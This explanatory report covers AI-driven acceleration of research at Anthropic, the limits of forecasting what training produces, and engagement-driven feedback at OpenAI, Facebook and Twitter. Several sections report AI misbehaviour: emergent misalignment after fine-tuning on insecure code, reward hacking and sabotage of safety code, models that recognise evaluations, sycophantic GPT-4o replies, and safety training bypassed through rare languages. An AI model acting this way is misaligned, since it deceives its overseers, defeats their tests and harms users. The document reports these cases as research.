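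She then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, companies offset this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary increase may be about tenfold. She pictures this as every researcher getting ten days for each calendar day, which is much more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

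Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. The next table uses the low, middle and high values from METR's judgment, assumes that *c* and *a* were equal, and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Labour needed if its exponent is 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 times |
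| 2 times | 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times | 214 times |

So doubling the pace could require from about five to nearly forty times the labour. Nobody reports that AI makes researchers 200 times as productive, so Anthropic is probably not in the bottom right corner. Either the pace has not tripled, or labour matters more than an exponent of 0.3 implies.

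METR's 80% figure lowers the middle estimate from nine times the labour to 6.8 times. If AI supplied 80% of the extra growth, it alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. For that to happen, algorithmic progress had to become 2.6 times as fast, which takes 6.8 times the labour.

Cotra warns in her headline that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up the researchers, who would build better models sooner. But her adjustment also implies that if the help from AI merely stopped growing, progress would fall back towards its old rate. The question is whether improvement outpaces the growing difficulty, which Chan and colleagues express as the ratio *r*. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the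 assessment, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

### How fast people think they work

Staff at Anthropic gave estimates close to Cotra's tenfold figure. The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5.

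The match supports the figure less than it appears to. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The polls are also not fully independent of METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, which METR based partly on surveys and interviews.

People have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work before. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

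That trial used tools from early 2025, and its result already looks somewhat dated. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported newer data. Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR also found that the experiment was becoming less reliable. Some developers would no longer take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help. The comparison therefore missed many of the cases in which AI would have saved the most time.

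The Slack answers would still indicate a large speedup if they were as inflated as the programmers' estimates in 2025. Those programmers believed they were 1.25 times as fast when they were about 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the 12 from the Slack answers by 1.5 still leaves 8. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same size when people judge a model that does hours of work while they are in a meeting.

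Part of the problem is that AI tools can increase the speed of work more than its value. In a May 2026 survey, people who use these tools gave a median estimate of three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave comparatively low estimates. An engineer may do a task three times as fast that was hardly worth doing, and a researcher with an AI assistant can run many experiments of little value.

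Counts of code need the same caution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the increase implies for a researcher's total output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried give a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. His result depends mostly on the assumption about quality and concision, because a model that writes 80 lines where a person would have written 20 raises the count without accomplishing more.

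Researchers have tried to define the productivity gain from AI without relying on lines of code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where the company would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all AI help but could do four hours of work in every hour. That work includes meetings, writing and thinking, as well as coding. In April 2026 the author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level. If Cotra is right, the company reached more than twice that level within about seven months.

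### Results on real research

Unlike most research, a benchmark task has a clear goal and a way to tell whether the model has met it. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks were flat, and OpenAI and Google have since released more figures he can use.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length that the Epoch index and METR's trend would predict. At 80% success, the prediction for the same model is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the prediction is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

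He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a more serious problem for the acceleration claim than the low level, which could just mean that real work is harder than a test. Progress could then still be speeding up from a lower start. Slow growth on real work suggests that some of the progress on benchmarks isn't reaching the work that produces the next model.

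Naam himself discusses two complications, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. People also give harder work to a better model. If researchers at OpenAI hand over only tasks they can reasonably hope the model will complete, the success rate may stay much the same while the tasks become harder for their length. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress.

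An unreliable model can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can quickly recognise when it has succeeded. If a model succeeds at an experiment 30% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 97% of the time. But the model saves her no time if she has to redo the experiment to find out which attempt worked. Naam's short horizons are compatible with METR's faster progress on well-specified tasks, because success is easiest to recognise on those tasks.

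*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on less precisely specified tasks. In a *shadow evaluation*, agents take on a research question that human researchers have already worked on but not yet published, so the model cannot have seen the answer. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two such questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

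Two cases can't establish a rate of failure, and Anthropic's newest internal models are more capable than Opus 4.8. But the cases show a familiar combination of good engineering and poor judgment about what to investigate. The Anthropic researchers METR spoke to also said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them rather than by contributing on its own.

### Who supplies the loop

Anthropic tries to measure how much of this work people still do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4 Claude "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at this level went from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and AI at least collaborates on more than 90%. No area that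 Anthropic measured had reached AL5. (Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.)

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but the share of tasks doesn't measure the share of progress. Those tasks might include most of the routine work and few of the important decisions. McCandlish says in his statement that METR found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

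This evidence suggests that people still drive AI development. They choose the research questions, decide which results to believe, pay for the chips and write many of the tasks. If METR's estimates are right, Anthropic would lose most of its acceleration if AI stopped helping, but it would still improve its models at roughly 1.2 times its old rate, at least until new ideas became hard enough to find that progress slowed.

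Crediting the current pace to constant human input alone is therefore misleading, because neither the number of researchers nor computing power has grown fast enough to explain it. But AI currently multiplies people's work, so even a tenfold multiplier would produce nothing without researchers. That would change if AI could start and finish important research without them, because its work would then add to theirs instead of multiplying it. METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. On Anthropic's own index, such work would count as AL5, where the figure is currently zero.

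## Can developers predict what training will produce?

If developers knew beforehand what each new model would do, they could prepare for it however fast development went. They can very accurately forecast a model's average error at predicting text. They are much worse at forecasting when a particular ability will appear, and probably worse still at forecasting how a model will behave.

### Scaling laws

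Pretraining reduces an error that researchers call the *loss*. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or about 8%, for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

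A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the loss to what went into training. A simple one is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, since most sentences can continue in more than one sensible way. Researchers find *E*, *a* and *b* by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. Other versions replace *C* with separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of data.

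Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and their losses are 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The improvement shrank by a fifth, from 0.20 to 0.16. If it keeps shrinking by a fifth, the next two improvements will be about 0.13 and 0.10. So before paying to train a model with 100 times the computing power of the third, the developer can forecast that its loss will be about 1.91.

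OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that a curve fitted only to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on code from the company's internal codebase. If GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, each smaller model would have cost at most $10,000.

Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, which is why developers and investors rely on them to plan spending. The researchers also warn that nobody has derived these laws from theory, so they could fail beyond the tested range. A model that meets its forecast can still disappoint. OpenAI, for example, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

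### Why the average hides particular abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that, oddly, a large model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities and outputs are not. They thought this combination was a problem. Developers build larger models quickly because they are fairly sure the models will be better and more useful, but they can't predict the consequences of releasing them.

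The combination is less strange given how little a single ability affects the average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on getting a sum right, and that a model goes from giving the right digit a probability of 10% to giving it 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average over all tokens falls by only about 0.0002. A developer watching the average would see it move from 1.9100 to 1.9098, even though the model had gone from very poor to fairly good at arithmetic.

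Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

OpenAI tried to forecast abilities as well as loss for GPT-4. Before training finished, it registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest, sorted the others into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them, and extrapolated the success rate for each group. The prediction it published, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. But the method works only for problems that smaller models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't cover the problems where a new ability would be most noticeable.

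GPT-4 also reversed a trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model is given a description of a bet and its outcome, and must say whether the person was right to take the bet given the odds. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, apparently because they based their answers on the outcome. GPT-4 did well, whereas extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

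### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term *emergent* for abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. It lists more than 100 examples and concludes that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic from a few worked examples appeared at about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> computing operations of training, while above-chance scores on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, took about 13 times as many.

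A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps might come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*<sup>10</sup>.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 50 tokens |
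|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | under 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Accuracy per token rises steadily down the left-hand column. But a researcher who records only whole answers sees almost none correct until accuracy per token reaches about 0.80, after which the share correct rises from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.60. With 50 tokens, the apparent jump comes later and is steeper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which accuracy and exact-match scores jump while the loss and the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly.

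Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them more harshly. This is good evidence that many jumps are due more to the scoring than to the model.

Developers may still be unable to foresee a model's abilities. Users often need the whole answer to be correct. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account, so a score that gives no credit for partly correct answers may be the one that matters outside the laboratory.

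Small errors in a smooth forecast also grow when a developer converts it into a forecast for whole answers. Suppose the developer predicts an accuracy of 0.93 per token and the model reaches 0.97. For ten-token answers, the predicted rate of fully correct answers would be 48% and the actual rate 74%. For 50-token answers, the predicted rate would be 3% and the actual rate 22%.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in a 2024 follow-up. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%, it will choose that answer when the three wrong ones have 20% each, but not when one of them has 45%. So even if the right answer's probability rises smoothly, developers also have to forecast how probability will shift among the wrong answers.

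The most basic difficulty is that developers can't draw a curve for a task until someone has chosen it. For example, nobody had a curve for whether OpenAI's isolated agents would set up their own message board.

### Sudden changes during training

Some jumps in ability remain when researchers change the scoring. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, which covers research on how abilities form during training, Kendiukhov (2025) cites tests in which sharp rises persisted under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous behaviour in small models using measures of their internal state, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some jumps might persist.

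The clearest example is *in-context learning*, a model's use of earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes later. Researchers followed 34 models through training and found that in-context learning improved abruptly in every model with more than one layer. It reduced the loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 afterwards. The change coincided with the formation of a small mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in the text.

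This change is sudden but not very hard to predict, though people in the emergence dispute sometimes treat suddenness and unpredictability as the same thing. The change came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the improvement was about the same across model sizes, so a researcher who has seen it once knows roughly when to expect it again.

Kendiukhov describes a similar result for harder abilities. Performance on some tasks is no better than guessing until the pretraining loss falls below a particular value, and then it improves steadily. Since developers can forecast the loss, they could in principle forecast when a model will cross that threshold. But somebody has to find the threshold first by training a model that crosses it, so companies at the frontier can't look it up in advance. A company two years behind can look up what happened to the leaders' models at the same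 loss, but it can't be certain of the same result, because differences in data and training methods may move the threshold.

In other cases developers can't use the loss to predict a change in what a model can do. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorise their examples and fail on new ones for thousands of further passes through the data, then quite suddenly get the new ones right, long after their training loss has stopped falling. Researchers call this *grokking*, and Kendiukhov cites work that also found it in the pretraining of large language models, where it affected different abilities at different times.

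Models can also lose abilities as they train. In experiments with synthetic data, models first learned to solve a task from examples in the prompt. With more training, they stopped using the examples and relied on solutions stored in their parameters, while the loss kept falling. A developer who tested the models halfway through and assumed they would keep this ability would have been wrong.

### Forecasting a test score

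Researchers have become better at predicting scores on tests that already exist. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a backtest, in which the forecaster sets aside a known result and tries to predict it from models trained with less compute. The goal was to predict the pass rate of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, with either one attempt or a hundred at each problem.

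The forecasts were useful if the largest model behind them used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. The error then settled at around 10% of the true value, so a forecast for a true pass rate of 50% would typically be off by about five percentage points. When the largest model used less computing power than that, the error grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a much larger gap in computing power, a factor of 10,000.

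Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, so a forecasting run at a hundredth of that would cost about $5 million. Developers can probably afford that to learn roughly how their next model will do on a familiar test after pretraining. But Pythia-12B is tiny by current standards, and the backtest covered only one family of models on one benchmark.

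More of the improvement in models now comes from post-training than it used to, and researchers have made progress in predicting its results too. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to reinforcement learning runs and predicted the later part of a very long run from its earlier part. They forecast success on the kind of problem the model was practising on, but did not try to forecast what else it might learn.

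Even a correct forecast is of little use once a test can no longer distinguish one model from the next. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported this problem with Anthropic's most concrete tests.

An ability can appear after training is over. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models became much better at this, without being made larger, once people asked them to work step by step. The ability depended partly on how people used the model, so no forecast based only on computing power could have included it. Developers now train models to reason in steps, but users may still find methods that nobody tried before release.

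### Insecure code and bad advice

A developer could know everything a model can do and still not know how it will behave. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, provides the most striking evidence that researchers can't reliably predict a model's behavior.

Researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. Unsurprisingly, the resulting model usually wrote insecure code. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for its thoughts about people and AI, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity. It recommended dangerous activities to a user who complained of boredom.

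On eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, the model gave such answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance, which better indicates how common the behaviour was. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

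A control experiment suggests that the insecure code alone was not the cause. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same code, but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure examples for a computer security class. That model did not start giving harmful answers elsewhere. Both datasets taught the same programming skill but implied different things about the assistant, and the model apparently generalised from those implications.

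Betley and colleagues had not been looking for this effect, and other experts did not expect it either. Before announcing the result, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real findings as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than surprise expressed afterwards, because people tend to find a result obvious once they know it.

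The training was artificial, since no company deliberately teaches its assistant to sabotage customers' code. But later in 2025, Anthropic reported a related effect in a model trained on real programming tasks. The model's training documents had described ways to cheat on such tasks. It learned to use these methods, and then also tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. This remedy closely resembles the security-class control. Developers can therefore learn from unexpected results like this one, though they could design the remedy only after seeing the problem.

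Less dramatic training can also have unexpected effects. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

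### How forecasters have done

People outside the companies can't run small models to predict the next large one, but they have publicly forecast progress for years. In mid-2021, machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on two tests by June 2022. Grey and Segerie (2025) describe the results in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
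|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |

On MMLU, the forecasters expected the score to rise 13 points from 44%, and it rose nearly twice that much. On MATH, many of them had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. The winning score came from Minerva, a model Google announced in late June. Google had trained it on a large amount of mathematical text, let it write out its working and taken the most common of many answers. The forecasters had therefore misjudged which methods people would think of, as well as what a larger model would achieve.

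In another survey, in mid-2022, machine learning experts expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay. ChatGPT could do it within months. Four years of slow improvement on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, also gave little indication of what a new method could do. Scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% that December.

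Grey and Segerie conclude that experts consistently underestimate progress, but some of their own figures are less one-sided. In Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023, the MATH result came in at the 41st percentile of the range he had predicted, so he had slightly overestimated the models. The MMLU result came in at the 66th percentile, so he had modestly underestimated them on that test. He had largely corrected his earlier mistake within a year, though Grey and Segerie report that other forecasters' predictions were still too low.

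More recent evidence again suggests that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records. The experts gave models an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of the benchmark's much harder research-level tier. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

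Public forecasts have sometimes been too high as well as too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a path to superhuman AI within a few years and makes specific predictions along the way. In early 2026 the group behind it graded the predictions for 2025. On average, progress on the quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule. The forecasters were grading their own work, but they published an unfavorable result. Development at Anthropic seems to have sped up since, so the same exercise for 2026 may turn out differently.

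Forecasts of what AI will do to an occupation can be wrong even when the technology improves as expected. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ many radiologists.

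The errors run in both directions, so moving every forecast a year earlier or later would not fix them. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark results more often than they have overestimated them, perhaps because developers work hardest on whatever the benchmarks measure. For planning, the size of the error may matter more than its direction. A regulator who is told to expect 13% and then sees 50% has lost the time set aside for preparing a response.

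### What developers admit

According to the international report from Bengio and colleagues, developers "cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train new models", and researchers can't reliably predict when specific abilities will appear. Researchers also disagree about how unpredictable jumps in ability are and whether better methods could forecast them. Independent experts wrote the report, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts.

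The report gives several reasons why developers can't fully predict what training will produce. The training objective captures only part of what developers want, since predicting the next word is not the same as being helpful. Safety training may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs, and people have bypassed it by asking in a language rare in the training data or by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testers also can't anticipate every use, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2023.

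Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October 2026. The New Republic quotes the company's statement that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Anthropic adds that this could lead to safety incidents, or force it to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a further warning that AI's contribution to Anthropic's research could make progress outpace the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

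Investors can sue a company whose prospectus hides a risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how often Anthropic expects to discover an ability late. It does show that the company considers late discovery a real enough possibility to warn its shareholders about, and that it doesn't claim its tests before release would rule it out.

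According to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic wrote in an earlier draft that models may be aware of its evaluations, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests out of five. The developer would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

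## Human feedback that changed systems in unintended ways

Developers can also miss a fault that many users notice within days. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The update had passed its tests, and users' ratings were one likely cause of the flattery. Social media companies had similar trouble years earlier, when they let users' reactions determine which posts everyone saw.

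### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model. This time the changes included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

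Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

Some expert testers, employees who had spent time talking to the model, warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. None of the release tests measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease.

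OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The new version praised users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that users complained the model was obsequious. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

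In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a more cautious explanation. It believed that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. User ratings are therefore a plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery they produced.

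OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It added that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier, so it had missed a change in how people used the model too.

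### How approval can outweigh quality

An invented example shows how a fairly small change in training can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 for quality and wins approval half the time. A flattering answer scores 0.7 and wins approval 80% of the time. If the reward is the quality score plus the approval rate multiplied by a weight *w*, training favours the flattering answer when

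0.7 + 0.8*w* > 1.0 + 0.5*w*

which is true whenever *w* is greater than 1. Below that point the ratings do no visible harm, and may well do some good by exposing answers that are rude or useless.

Two changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together, as the same figures show. The next table starts with a weight of 1 on quality and 0.6 on approval. One change raises the approval weight, and the other lowers the quality weight.

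| Training setup | Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| More weight on approval | 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| Less weight on quality | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that the frank answer still scored higher. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher by only 0.03, but reinforcement learning applies that advantage repeatedly, so the model's behavior can change much more than the weights did.

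An A/B test based on approval would miss the problem because it would measure much the same signal that had caused it. Approval would rise from 50% to 80%, and the update would look like a great success. A test for flattery could help, either by stopping the release or by feeding into the quality score. If it lowered the flattering answer's quality from 0.7 to 0.4, the weight on approval would have to exceed 2 for that answer to score higher overall.

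The example assumes that approval and quality differ, and they often do because users rate an answer before they see its results. Someone who quits a job because of a flattering answer presses thumbs-up long before finding out how quitting turned out. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than button presses.

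### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage interaction between friends and family. He cited research showing that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents, also describes a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and Facebook feared that users might eventually leave.

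Engineers assigned points to each kind of reaction and ranked posts to encourage the reactions worth the most. A like was worth 1 point, an emotion emoji or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. The totals were also adjusted for how closely the people were connected. A comment earned the same points whether it was hostile or friendly. Without the adjustment for closeness, a photo of a new dog with 50 likes would score 50 points, and a post that provoked two long, furious comments would score 60.

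Some of what followed was intended. People spent less time on the site, the fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts were doing best and his staff felt pressure to make bad content. (He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.)

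Publishers and politicians had worked out what the formula rewarded. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from making half its posts negative to making 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. In the GPT-4o case training changed only the model, but at Facebook the ranking also changed what people wrote, and those posts then went back into the ranking.

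The documents are good evidence of what staff believed but weaker evidence of how much political anger the ranking caused. Hagey and Horwitz report that insults and threats on public political pages in Spain rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angry on any website. Facebook said in its defence that such divisions were much older, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is true, but it does not answer the narrower complaint that the ranking rewarded political parties for making those divisions worse.

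### What Twitter's ranking selected

Outside researchers more carefully tested a similar ranking system used by Twitter (now X). In early 2023, Twitter chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply, retweet or linger for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's choices with a feed of the latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

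In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order. Twitter did not randomly assign people to different feeds, so the study did not test how months on each feed would affect them. But because every participant rated both sets, neither differences between users nor their choice of whom to follow could explain the result.

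The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the plain feed.

| Participants' rating | Ranked feed compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
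| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that people slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the plain feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the company could increase use while showing people political tweets they said they didn't want.

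Milli and colleagues found that readers of the ranked feed felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because a company that wants people to return would presumably try to please them.

Asking users what they want to see is a partial remedy at best. When the researchers reordered the tweets by each person's stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preferences instead of clicks might therefore make a feed less angry but more one-sided.

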